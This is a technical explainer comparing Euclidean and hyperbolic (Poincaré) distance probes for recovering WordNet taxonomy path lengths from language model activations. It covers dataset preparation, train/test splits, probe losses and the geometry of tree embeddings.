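# Euclidean and hyperbolic distance probes for recovering taxonomy path lengths from language model activations

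## What the probes measure and what is in dispute

A distance probe is a small function trained to estimate how far apart two words are in a taxonomy from the vectors a language model computes for them. The taxonomy is usually WordNet, a large English database that arranges nouns from general to specific. If the estimates are also accurate for words not used in training, the vectors carry some information about which things are kinds of others.

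A Euclidean probe measures distance in ordinary flat space. A hyperbolic probe measures it in a curved space that has far more room within the same radius, which suits trees, and taxonomies are nearly trees. Researchers who compare the two want to know whether the hyperbolic probe needs fewer dimensions to reproduce the taxonomy. They also want to know what needing fewer dimensions would imply about the language model, which is much harder to establish.

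### Activations and WordNet

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called an activation, for every token from the vectors of the layer below. Many papers, including *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), call activations "hidden states". BERT-large, an early Google model often used in probing work, has 24 layers, so it produces 24 activations to probe for the word "dog" in a sentence, each a vector of 1,024 numbers.

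How well a probe recovers taxonomy distances depends on the layer. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained Euclidean probes on WordNet distances across the layers of several models. In every model, the scores rose from the early layers towards the middle and fell again near the end. They conclude that the model needs several steps of computation to assemble the taxonomy, which is not already present in the input word vectors. Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) does for grammar.

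WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a single sense shared by all the words that can express it. "Dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris" belong to one synset, and a word with several senses belongs to several. Each synset links upward to its hypernym, the more general concept directly above it. The links from dog run through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate to animal. Every chain of nouns ends at the same synset, "entity", according to WordNet's *uniqbeg* (2006), a page of the database's manual. *Intrinsic Associative Memory on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) counts 82,115 noun synsets in version 3.0. It also describes the structure as a directed acyclic graph, which means that the links never loop but, unlike in a tree, a synset may have more than one hypernym.

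The probes must predict path length, the number of hypernym links on the shortest route between two synsets. The path length from dog to canine is 1. The path length from dog to cat is 4, going up through canine to carnivore, then down through feline to cat. The path length from dog to mammal is also 4, but that route only goes up. Path length therefore does not distinguish an ancestor from a concept on another branch, and a probe that predicted it perfectly would still not reveal which of two concepts is more general. The definition is also common outside probing. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025) uses it to grade how distant a match a search system can find.

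### How a probe works, and why it stays simple

To probe a model, a researcher freezes its parameters, runs text through it, collects the activations and trains a small separate map on them. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) was an early use of this method for WordNet distances in BERT. It adapted a probe for syntax that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had published a year earlier. In a syntactic tree, the nodes are the words of one sentence and the edges join words that depend on each other grammatically. The probe predicts the number of edges between two words. The method is almost unchanged when WordNet replaces the syntactic tree.

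In the Euclidean version, a single matrix maps each activation to a shorter vector. The distance between two of these vectors, usually squared, is the predicted path length. The probe dimension, k, is the number of coordinates in the shorter vector.

Researchers mostly score these probes by Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of all word pairs by true path length with their ranking by the probe's output. The score is 1 when the two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Only the order counts, so a probe that outputs double the true distance for every pair still scores 1.

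With k = 200, Orhan and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.41 on the whole noun graph for Llama 2 13B and 0.29 for the smaller Pythia 1.4B. They also trained two-dimensional probes for plotting, which placed the largest categories sensibly but needed more coordinates to recover the smaller branches and exact links. Limisiewicz and Mareček report 0.82 for a standard Euclidean probe on BERT-large, but this figure is not comparable because they scored pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs that occur in the same sentence, then averaged over sentences. That test is probably easier than ordering pairs from all over WordNet.

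*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes the usual inference for grammar, that if a probe performs well on a model's representations, the model implicitly encodes syntax. It also notes that a probe and a parser (a program meant to produce the best parse it can) differ mainly in what the researcher wants from them. This is a problem for the inference, because a probe with enough capacity can compute the answer itself. Orhan and colleagues therefore use only linear maps. They argue that a non-linear probe could recover the target distances from arbitrary representations, whereas later neurons in the model could use anything that a linear map can read out.

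*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect of giving a probe extra capacity. A linear Euclidean probe recovered 20.1% of parse-tree edges from ELMo0, the bottom layer of an older model, which computes each word's vector from its characters and has no access to the rest of the sentence. Adding a GRU, a small recurrent network that reads the sentence word by word, in front of the probe raised the figure to 68.4%. On a middle layer of BERT, which does carry syntax, the same addition raised it only from 73.8% to 79.3%. The GRU had learned to parse, which shrank the gap between the two inputs from 54 points to 11 and made the probe much less useful for telling them apart.

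Even a small probe can give misleading results if its training and test sets share words. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) recounts a test by Ravichander and colleagues, who used a probe with one hidden layer to detect hypernym pairs from WordNet. Accuracy was above 0.90 when only the hypernym was new to the probe, but fell below 0.60, close to guessing, when both words were new. The higher accuracy mostly reflects what the probe learned about particular words in training.

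### Why hyperbolic space suits trees

If every node in a tree has b children, the tree has bᵈ nodes at depth d, so the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. An embedding that preserves path length must place all the nodes at depth d at a distance from the root that grows only in proportion to d.

With b = 2, there are 1,024 nodes at depth 10 and about a million at depth 20. The deeper nodes should lie twice as far from the root, and there are about a thousand times as many of them to keep apart. Doubling the radius of a flat disc multiplies its area by only 4. In a flat ball of ten dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 1,024, which matches the increase in nodes. But going from depth 20 to depth 40 multiplies the nodes by about another million, and the volume again by only 1,024. Euclidean volume grows polynomially, as the radius to the power of the dimension,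 so in any fixed dimension it eventually grows too slowly for a tree that keeps branching. Real taxonomies do stop branching, so the practical question for WordNet is how many dimensions are enough.

In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with radius. In the standard hyperbolic plane, each further unit of radius multiplies the area of a fairly large disc by roughly 2.7. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, call hyperbolic space a continuous version of a tree. They describe how to fit a regular tree into just two dimensions by placing the nodes at each level on a circle around the root. Each circle's radius is proportional to its level, and the circles lengthen fast enough to hold the nodes.

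Curvature measures how strongly a space departs from flatness. Euclidean space has zero curvature, a sphere has positive curvature and hyperbolic space has negative curvature (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*). A sphere has less room within a given radius than a flat sheet, while a negatively curved surface has more, like the frilly edge of a lettuce leaf, which has too much surface to lie flat.

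The Poincaré ball represents the whole of infinite hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball by shrinking distances more and more towards the edge. Two points near the edge can look close together but be very far apart, and the edge itself is infinitely far from every point inside. A taxonomy fits in the ball with "entity" at the centre and the most specific terms near the edge. Unless two points near the edge are close neighbours, the shortest route between them bends in towards the centre and out again, much as the route from dog to cat goes up to carnivore and back down. Like a Euclidean probe, a Poincaré probe applies a linear map to the activations, but it then applies a fixed function that places the result in the ball.

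### The two questions

One question is whether a Poincaré probe recovers the taxonomy with fewer coordinates than a Euclidean probe needs. An experiment could test this by training both probes at the same k, for a range of k, and comparing their correlations on held-out words. Nobody seems to have published that experiment for WordNet distances and language model activations. The nearest evidence comes from grammar, where a Poincaré probe that Chen and colleagues limited to 64 coordinates recovered 83.7% of the parse edges from a middle layer of BERT, against 79.8% for a Euclidean probe. The advantage was largest at low dimensions.

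The other question is whether the language model or the probe explains the result, if the Poincaré probe does need fewer dimensions. The activations themselves might arrange concepts hyperbolically, and the Poincaré probe might do better because it matches that arrangement. Or the activations might hold the taxonomy in some other layout, perhaps a flat one, and the Poincaré ball might simply represent trees better. The answer matters for model design. Patil and colleagues survey language models built to work in hyperbolic space, and they cite measurements of tree-like token embeddings as support for building them. A win for the Poincaré probe would look like further support, but if the gain came from the probe, it would only be a reason to use hyperbolic read-outs.

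Embeddings trained without a language model show why an answer about dimensions does not settle the attribution. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, trained free embeddings of the WordNet nouns, in which each noun's position is learned directly and is not constrained by activations. They trained these embeddings in both Euclidean space and the Poincaré ball, then scored out of 100 how reliably the concepts above a noun in the taxonomy were nearer to it than other concepts were. With 10 dimensions, the Poincaré embedding scored 88.7 and the Euclidean embedding scored 4.5. With 50 dimensions, the Poincaré embedding scored 89.3 and the Euclidean 88.9. With 100, the Euclidean embedding scored higher, 91.7 to 89.2.

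If a hyperbolic probe of a language model's activations far outperformed a Euclidean one at 10 dimensions but had no lead at 50, the result would clearly show that the hyperbolic probe needs fewer dimensions. It would be no evidence that the activations are hyperbolic, because Bansal and Benton obtained the same pattern from WordNet alone, so the gap between the probes has more than one explanation. A high correlation on unseen words would still show that the activations carry the taxonomy, because a linear map cannot place each word arbitrarily.

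Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection, at least for grammar. Their linear Poincaré probe recovered no more edges than the Euclidean one on ELMo0 and on a baseline that contains only word order, so it is not just a stronger parser. This leaves open whether a tree encoded in any set of vectors, whatever their geometry, would be easier to recover after mapping them into a space with more room. They themselves write that "we cannot conclude that the syntactic subspaces are indeed hyperbolic".

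Yang and colleagues measure the raw distances between hidden states without a probe. They argue that probing tests whether a feature can be recovered from the hidden states, but does not directly test whether the distances among those states behave like a hierarchy.

A model's activations could be tree-like without the model having any special mechanism for hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. From that alone, they derive a geometry in which the main directions of variation separate broad branches first (animals from plants) and finer ones later (birds from fish). They find this geometry in word2vec, an embedding method that learns from co-occurrence counts, and in the output word vectors of Google's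 Gemma 2B.

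## Preparing the taxonomy distances and the activations

Both probes learn from the same word pairs, with a true path length for each pair and an activation for each word. A researcher has to decide how to prepare this data before training either probe, and some of these decisions can change a score by more than the choice between Euclidean and hyperbolic distance does.

### A seven-node taxonomy

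A toy taxonomy makes the choices easier to follow. "Entity" is at the top, with animal and vehicle below it. Dog and cat are below animal, and car and truck are below vehicle. These are the path lengths:

| | entity | animal | vehicle | dog | cat | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| animal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| vehicle | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
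| dog | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| cat | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| car | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| truck | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The seven nodes form 21 pairs. Six have path length 1, seven have length 2, four have length 3 and four have length 4. Dog and cat are only 2 apart because the toy taxonomy omits canine, feline and carnivore.

There are three ways to divide any four nodes of a tree into two pairs. If we add the path lengths within the two pairs for each division, the two largest of the three sums are always equal. For dog, cat, car and truck, pairing dog with cat and car with truck gives 2 + 2 = 4, and each of the other two pairings gives 4 + 4 = 8. If a set of distances obeys this rule for every four points, it is a tree metric, meaning that some tree reproduces the distances exactly.

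### One parent or several

WordNet breaks this rule because some synsets have more than one hypernym. *Sample usage for wordnet*, a manual page for the Python toolkit NLTK, lists two for dog: canine and domestic animal. Canine is six links below animal and domestic animal is one, so dog is seven links below animal by one route and two by the other. Path length uses the shorter route.

This makes some of the distances odd. Dog is 4 from mammal and 4 from vertebrate, but 3 from chordate and 2 from animal, because the shortest path from dog to chordate goes up to animal and back down. Cat's only hypernym is feline, so climbing from cat to animal takes seven links, but a path through dog takes six. The distance from dog to cat is still 4, since NLTK gives their path similarity as 0.2, which is 1 divided by one more than the path length.

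Dog, carnivore, mammal and animal show the failure of the four-node rule. Using only the synsets above dog, the three sums are:

- dog–mammal plus carnivore–animal: 4 + 4 = 8
- dog–carnivore plus mammal–animal: 2 + 3 = 5
- dog–animal plus carnivore–mammal: 2 + 2 = 4

The two largest sums differ by 3, so no tree has these distances. (Gromov δ measures this gap.)

A researcher who keeps the whole graph should also check how the software computes distance. NLTK's built-in function considers only paths through a shared ancestor, so it puts canine and domestic animal 7 links apart, even though dog is one link from each. No probe can fit all three distances, because two points that are each 1 away from a third can be at most 2 apart, or 4 if the probe uses squared distance. A breadth-first search that follows links both up and down gives a distance of 2, which avoids the problem.

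The alternative is to keep one parent per node, which turns WordNet into a tree. Every pair then has exactly one route, so both ways of computing distance agree. A tree also allows the best free embeddings to be used as a reference. Ayoughi, Mettes and Groth (2025), in *Minimizing Hyperbolic Embedding Distortion with LLM-Guided Hierarchy Restructuring*, advise against multiple inheritance because the most accurate hyperbolic embedding algorithms do not support it. Those algorithms place the root at the centre and then arrange each node's children around that node, so no node can have more than one parent. The gradient-trained method of Nickel and Kiela accepts any graph, but Ayoughi and colleagues report that its distortion is about ten times that of the most accurate algorithms.

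However, the choice of parent can change the distances considerably. If dog keeps canine as its parent, it is 4 links from cat and 7 from animal. If it keeps domestic animal, it is 9 from cat and 2 from animal. Choosing at random would produce such differences throughout the taxonomy, so a fixed rule is better. One option is to keep the parent on the longest route to "entity". For dog, that parent is canine, because the route through it has 13 links and the route through domestic animal has 8. This rule tends to keep the finer classification, but it discards the fact that dogs are domestic animals, which a language model may well represent.

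Pruning could also bias the comparison in favour of the Poincaré probe, because it removes long loops, which fit poorly in hyperbolic space. The two routes from dog to animal, for example, form a loop of nine links. It seems best to run the main comparison on the pruned tree and then repeat it on the full graph.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* keeps the graph but drops pairs with more than one possible distance. This removed only 5% of its indirect pairs, each of which consists of a concept and one of its ancestors. The loss would probably be larger for arbitrary pairs, since a second parent above either word can create another path between them.

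### Choosing a sense

Path length is defined between synsets, but a language model takes words as input. "Dog" has seven noun senses in WordNet, including a frankfurter, a contemptible man and an iron support for logs in a fireplace. The researcher must decide which sense the activation represents before assigning "dog" a distance from "cat".

The easiest rule is to take the first sense listed, which is usually the most common. This is reasonable for a word shown alone, but it mislabels "dog" whenever the word means a hot dog.

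Another option is to use only words with a single sense, as *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) did in its tests of BERT. This removes the labelling problem, but it also excludes "dog" and a large share of everyday vocabulary. The remaining words are rarer on average, which may lower the scores. In that paper, the nouns whose category BERT named correctly appeared about 5,100 times each in Wikipedia on average, and the nouns it got wrong appeared about 4,360 times.

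Using sense-tagged text makes it possible to keep ambiguous words in the dataset. In SemCor, a collection of 352 articles, annotators marked the WordNet sense of every noun, verb, adjective and adverb. *Relation Geometry* used 68,228 noun occurrences from SemCor, covering 10,409 senses, after filtering that removed multi-word phrases and named entities, whose meaning depends on encyclopaedic knowledge. The main drawbacks are limited coverage, since WordNet has about eight times as many noun synsets, and age, since the articles come from a corpus of pre-1970s English.

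In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) used a different tagged source, the definitions in WordNet itself. They trained a classifier to decide whether one synset lies above another and found that contextual models such as BERT scored almost the same however many senses a word had. This suggests that ambiguous words need not be excluded if the text makes the sense clear. But definitions, unlike most text, often explain a concept by naming a broader one, so "dog" will tend to appear in definitions of dog breeds. An activation taken from such a definition may reflect the taxonomy in the surrounding words as well as what the model learned about dogs.

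### From text to activations

The researcher can give the model a bare word, a word in a fixed template such as "I saw a dog", or a word in a natural sentence. A bare word has no context to show which sense is meant. A causal model reads only from left to right, so it also has no context for the first word of a sentence, and *Relation Geometry* excludes first words for this reason.

A template gives every word the same context, so differences between activations come from the words. But the template's wording can matter. Ravichander and colleagues had BERT complete 576 sentences such as "A robin is a ...", choosing from nine categories. BERT was right 67.5% of the time, but only 44.1% when the sentence was plural ("robins are ..."), and it got both forms right for only 36.6% of the nouns. The study tested BERT's predictions rather than distances between activations, but its results are a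 good reason to average over several templates.

Natural sentences specify a word's sense better and reflect how people use the word. They also add variation unrelated to the taxonomy, which averaging over several sentences per sense reduces. How much the context matters depends on the model. *Relation Geometry* trained probes to classify the relation between two words, then removed either the word's identity or its correct context. For hypernyms in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the word's identity lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) by 0.17, while removing the context lowered it by 0.06. For ModernBERT, which reads in both directions, the drops were 0.11 and 0.15. Choosing sentences carefully therefore matters more for a comparison on a BERT-style model than for one on a causal model.

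Many words span several tokens, but the probe needs one vector for each word. *Relation Geometry* averages the token activations, as does *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), which trains distance probes for grammar. In a causal model, the alternative is to use the activation at the word's last token, the only one computed from the whole word. Averaging may also make words look related because they share a token. Ravichander and colleagues found that BERT sometimes predicted part of a noun as its category, as in "a penknife is a pen". Using only single-token words avoids the need to combine activations but leaves a smaller vocabulary of more common words.

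The best layer differs between models. Aspillaga and colleagues obtained their best single-layer score from layer 14 of BERT-large but from layer 6 of XLNet-large, which has the same depth. The researcher should therefore run both probes on every layer. If only one layer can be used, the researcher should choose it separately for each probe, using validation words that are not in the test set. Running both probes on the layer that is best for the Euclidean probe would favour that probe over the Poincaré probe.

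Aspillaga and colleagues also report that linear maps of the Hewitt and Manning kind did not recover WordNet's structure, and they used a classifier with a hidden layer instead. Their conclusion that models do not encode this knowledge linearly is hard to reconcile with the linear results of Orhan and colleagues and of Limisiewicz and Mareček. The task may partly explain the conflict, because Aspillaga and colleagues wanted to know which of two concepts is more general, and path length does not show that.

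The researcher should subtract the mean activation from every vector before training. This does not affect the Euclidean probe, which uses the difference between two activations, so the mean cancels. The Poincaré probe, however, maps each word into the ball separately, and distances there depend on how far the points are from the centre. Activations often share a large common component, which would push all the words towards the same side of the ball and could make the Poincaré probe less accurate.

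*Learning to Read Out* (2026) centres a model's output word vectors in this way before probing them for WordNet categories. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* standardises the activations. *H-Probes* (2026), which also recovers tree distances, first compresses the activations to their main directions of variation. Its probes improved as the number of directions rose to 50. Both probes should use the same preprocessing, with means and scales computed only from the training words.

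### Sampling pairs

Random pairs of nodes make a poor training set because most are far apart. In a tree where every node has two children, there are 1,024 nodes at depth 10. For any one of them, about half of the other 1,023 are across the root, at path length 20, and another quarter are at path length 18. Only one, its sibling, is at path length 2. A probe that always predicted 19 would be off by just 1 for about three-quarters of these pairs without learning anything about the tree.

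WordNet branches less regularly, but short distances are still rare. Its 82,115 noun synsets form about 3.4 billion pairs, and pruning WordNet to a tree leaves direct links between only 82,114 of those pairs, or one in 41,000.

The remedy is to sample roughly equal numbers of pairs at each path length and to limit how often any one word appears, because concepts with many close relatives would otherwise dominate the short distances. Weighting can be used instead of resampling. For example, *H-Probes* trains a separate probe for a node's depth and gives less weight to the most common depths.

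Balancing also changes what the score means, so a correlation on balanced pairs is not comparable with one on random pairs. Aspillaga and colleagues give a similar warning about their classifier, which was scored on a balanced set, because rebuilding the real graph would involve far more unrelated pairs. It helps to report the correlation for both samples and the average error at each path length, since a probe may separate animals from vehicles well but fail to order the close relatives of dog by distance.

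Results also vary by WordNet branch. Aspillaga and colleagues found that BERT had an F1 score of 0.82 on artefacts but 0.48 on taxonomic groups (such as biological genera), while GPT-2 scored 0.79 and 0.30. The Euclidean and hyperbolic probes should therefore use exactly the same pairs, because a different mix of branches could easily produce a gap that looks like an effect of geometry.

*Relation Geometry* removes pairs of words from the same sentence because their co-occurrence might give the probe a shortcut, and it suggests that this may have happened with Limisiewicz and Mareček's data. The two activations share a context, so each may contain information about the other word. Taking each activation from a different sentence avoids this.

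### Splitting by pair, word or subtree

The most lenient split holds out pairs at random. In the toy taxonomy, the probe might train on every pair except dog–truck and then predict the distance for dog–truck. Both words appear in many training pairs, so the probe could do well by memorizing a position for each word. This is a serious risk when activations have many dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions and fewer than 1,024 training words, a linear map can usually place those words anywhere.

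In a word split, the researcher holds out some words and tests the probe only on pairs of held-out words. If cat and truck are held out of the toy taxonomy, the only test pair is cat–truck. Ten pairs remain for training, and the researcher must discard the other ten because each mixes a held-out word with a training word. *Relation Geometry* follows this rule, dividing its words into four parts and testing on each in turn. If the pairs were chosen at random, each round would leave about 56% of them for training and 6% for testing.

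All forms of a word must go in the same set when the data is split into training and test sets. *Learning to Read Out* notes that a random split of a model's vocabulary can put "dog" in the training set and "Dog" in the test set, and it repeats its analysis with the forms grouped together. For a distance probe, synonyms must also be grouped, because "dog" and "domestic dog" belong to the same synset and therefore have the same distance to every other synset.

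The test of hypernym pairs by Ravichander and colleagues shows how much the split can matter. When the probe had seen the hypernyms in training but not the more specific words, its accuracy was 92.8%. When both words were new, it was 58.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. (*Relation Geometry* swaps the two words in its account of this test, so accounts that rely on it wrongly give the hypernym as the new word in the easier condition.)

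A probe that saw only the hypernym scored 48.4%, so the high score was not simply due to some hypernyms being correct more often than others. The probe had probably learned to recognise members of particular categories. It could recognise a new bird because it had learned how birds appear in BERT's activations, but this did not help it with a category absent from its training data. The test drew on only nine categories, so a probe trained on more of them might generalise better. Even so, the second test gives little evidence of the general hypernym relation that the 92.8% score alone would have suggested.

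*Relation Geometry* also reported modest scores on stricter data, with no words shared between training and test and no pairs from the same sentence. Its probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 0.49 on hypernyms, only 0.25 above a probe trained on random vectors. The main results used the final layer, where Orhan and colleagues found WordNet distances harder to recover than in the middle layers, so 0.49 is probably not the best score possible with this model.

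A word split still leaves close relatives in the training set. If "corgi" is held out but "dalmatian" is not, the probe can place "corgi" correctly just because its activation resembles that of "dalmatian". A subtree split prevents this by holding out a whole branch. In the toy taxonomy, the probe would train on entity, animal, dog and cat, then predict the three distances among vehicle, car and truck. The test by Ravichander and colleagues in which both words are new comes close to this, since holding out "bird" also removes the training examples that correctly pair birds with it.

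A good score on a held-out branch would be strong evidence that the probe has found a general layout, but a poor score is harder to interpret. The model may not encode that branch, or it may encode it in directions the probe discards because they did not help with the training branches. Pairs within one branch also cover a narrower range of path lengths, which tends to lower the correlation. The word split is therefore the better basis for the main comparison, with the subtree split as a harder test of both probes.

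## Training the Euclidean probe

The only trained part of the Euclidean probe is its matrix, B, which has k rows and one column for each number in the activation. If hᵢ is the activation for word i, the predicted path length between words i and j is

d²(i, j) = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The right-hand side squares each coordinate of the difference between the two mapped points and adds up the squares. Training adjusts B to reduce the average absolute error over the N training pairs, where tᵢⱼ is the true path length:

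loss = (1/N) Σ |tᵢⱼ − d²(i, j)|

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced this probe to recover parse trees. On layer 16 of BERT-large, its predicted distances had an average Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the true distances. The correlation was 0.44 on the context-free ELMo0 vectors and 0.73 when they passed those vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. Much of a high correlation can therefore come from information that is not specific to a trained model.

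Their loss averages over the word pairs in each sentence so that long sentences do not dominate. For pairs sampled from across a taxonomy, the plain average above is enough. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, which accompanies the paper, omits the absolute value signs from the loss. Minimizing that version would make the probe's distances grow without limit, because overshooting the true distance would lower the loss.

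Absolute error is a sensible choice for WordNet because some words will be labelled with the wrong sense, which can give a pair a very large error. Such a pair would influence B in proportion to its error if the loss were squared error, but with absolute error its influence does not grow with the size of the error.

Hewitt and Manning trained their probe for up to 40 passes through the data, using the Adam optimiser with an initial learning rate of 0.001. They cut the rate tenfold whenever the validation loss stopped improving. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* uses the same loss, optimiser and initial rate, with k = 64 and up to 100 passes.

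### Only M = BᵀB matters

Expanding the formula for the squared distance gives

d²(i, j) = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀM(hᵢ − hⱼ), where M = BᵀB

so the predictions depend on B only through M. Rotating all the mapped points together changes B but leaves every distance the same. In symbols, a rotation U satisfies UᵀU = I, the identity matrix, so (UB)ᵀ(UB) = BᵀUᵀUB = BᵀB. Two training runs can therefore end with very different matrices B and make identical predictions. To compare runs, a researcher should compare M, and should not read any meaning into single coordinates of the mapped points.

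The rank of M is at most k, so the probe measures differences along at most k directions of the activation space. For 1,024-dimensional activations, setting k = 64 reduces the number of free parameters in M from 524,800 at full rank to 63,520.

When k equals the activation dimension, the training problem is convex in M, so any local minimum is also a global one, though several matrices may tie for the lowest loss. For a given pair of words, d² is a weighted sum of the entries of M, so the error changes linearly as M changes. The absolute value of a linear function is convex, and so is an average of convex functions, which makes the loss convex. The permitted matrices M are those that never give a negative squared distance, and averaging two of them gives another permitted matrix.

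The loss is not convex in B, even at full rank. Suppose activations have one coordinate, two words differ by 1, and their path length is 1. The loss is then |1 − b²|, which is 0 at b = 1 and b = −1 but rises to 1 at b = 0. The two minima are equivalent because both give M = 1. More generally, when B is square, a small change in B can produce any permitted small change in M, so every local minimum in B is also global. Training can still stall at B = 0, where the gradient vanishes, so B should start from small random values.

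Limiting k removes the guarantee. With two-dimensional activations and k = 1, one probe might use only the first coordinate and another only the second:

M₁ = [1 0; 0 0] and M₂ = [0 0; 0 1]

When k = 1, two matrices that each use a different single coordinate both have rank 1, but their average has rank 2, which k = 1 does not allow. The permitted matrices therefore do not form a convex set, and training from different starting points can end at different losses.

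The comparison with the Poincaré probe is most interesting at small k, where a single unlucky Euclidean run, say at k = 10, could be mistaken for a hyperbolic advantage. The researcher should train from several random starts at each k and report the spread. It also helps to fit the full-rank probe first. No smaller Euclidean probe can reach a lower training loss, and the k most important directions of the full-rank probe's M make a good additional starting point. A smaller probe may still do better on new words, because the full-rank probe may memorise the training pairs.

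### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because doing so worked much better in practice, but they left open why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave an explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Squared Euclidean distance can exactly reproduce the path lengths of a branching tree, which plain Euclidean distance cannot do in any number of dimensions.

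Plain Euclidean distance cannot reproduce the path lengths in even the toy taxonomy. Animal has three neighbours (entity, dog and cat), each 1 from animal and 2 from one another. Animal must therefore lie exactly halfway between dog and entity on a straight line, and also halfway between dog and cat. That puts entity and cat at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Plain distance can reproduce only trees that are chains with no branches.

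With squared distance, the solution is to give each link in the tree its own axis, at right angles to all the others. The root goes at the origin, and every other node takes its parent's position plus one unit along the axis of the link between them. The toy taxonomy has six links, so it needs six axes, which the table names after the lower node of each link:

| | animal | vehicle | dog | cat | car | truck |
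|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| vehicle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dog and cat differ on two axes, so their squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2, which is their path length. Dog and truck differ on four axes (animal, vehicle, dog and truck), so their squared distance is 4. Squared distance equals path length for every pair because the route between two nodes crosses each link at most once, and each link it crosses adds 1 to the squared distance. By Pythagoras' theorem, a route of m links at right angles spans an unsquared distance of √m, so dog and truck are 2 apart.

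Each coordinate is 1 if the node belongs to a particular category and 0 if it does not. A language model that represents "is an animal" and "is a vehicle" as separate directions in its activations would already have something close to this layout, and a linear map could pick out those directions. We would therefore expect the squared Euclidean probe to score well on a model that stores categories as roughly independent features, even without curved geometry.

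Two is also the smallest power that works for every tree. Coenen and colleagues prove this using a node with many children. With a power of 1.5, for example, the children would have to be at distance 1 from their parent and about 1.587 from one another. Five points at distance 1 from a centre cannot all be more than about 1.581 apart, so this power cannot fit a node with five children. Powers above 2 can also fit every tree, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting layouts.

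The axes need not be exactly at right angles. If each link gets a random direction in a space with many dimensions, any two links will be nearly perpendicular, and the squared distances will be approximately right. Coenen and colleagues call this a random branch embedding and point out that building it takes only local information, since each node needs to know only its parent's position. They suggest that such layouts could be a useful alternative to hyperbolic embeddings of trees. For a path of m links in D dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distance is m√(2/D), or about 0.18 for a path of 4 links in 1,024 dimensions. (The paper gives a smaller value, √(m/2k), which does not follow from its own assumptions.)

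Squared distance can also fit some of the loops created by keeping all of WordNet's hypernym links. A loop of four links fits exactly as a square with sides of length 1, because opposite corners are two links apart and have a squared distance of 2. Longer single loops also fit exactly, but several loops that share nodes may not. This adds to the risk that pruning links favours the Poincaré probe.

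Squaring the distances preserves their order, so it does not change a trained probe's Spearman correlation, but it does change which B training finds. *H-Probes* fits unsquared Euclidean distances to tree distances by minimising the squared error, using five dimensions by default. Unsquared Euclidean distances cannot exactly match the distances in any tree with a branch, so the paper's scores are not a good guide to how well a probe with squared distance could do.

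The squared distance across direct hypernym links should average 1, which is worth checking after training. Coenen and colleagues did this check for parse trees in BERT and found averages from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. A rank correlation over all pairs can hide such differences. In WordNet, they might show up as branches in which the probe stretches or shrinks every link.

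An exact layout needs one axis per link, so the number of nodes affects the choice of k. Hewitt and Manning saw no improvement in parsing accuracy beyond k = 64 or 128, and found it curious that three different models needed about the same number. Tree size could be part of the reason, since they computed correlations on sentences of 5 to 50 words, and a 50-word tree needs only 49 axes. Later work on grammar often keeps k = 64, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* does, but that doesn't justify using 64 for WordNet. The pruned noun tree has 82,114 links, far more than the number of coordinates in an activation, so any Euclidean probe of the whole tree can only approximate its path lengths.

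### The depth probe

Depth is the number of links between a synset and the root. Unlike path length, it shows which of two concepts is more general whenever one lies above the other. Hewitt and Manning's depth probe predicts it as the squared length of a single mapped activation:

depth(i) ≈ (Bhᵢ)ᵀ(Bhᵢ)

The loss is again the average absolute error, and the probe trains its own B. In the one-axis-per-link layout, the squared length of a node's vector is the number of 1s in its row, which is also the node's depth (0 for entity, 1 for animal and 2 for dog). Multiplying the rows for dog and cat coordinate by coordinate and adding the products gives 1, the depth of animal, their lowest shared ancestor. The path length between dog and cat is the sum of their depths minus twice the depth of animal, or 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

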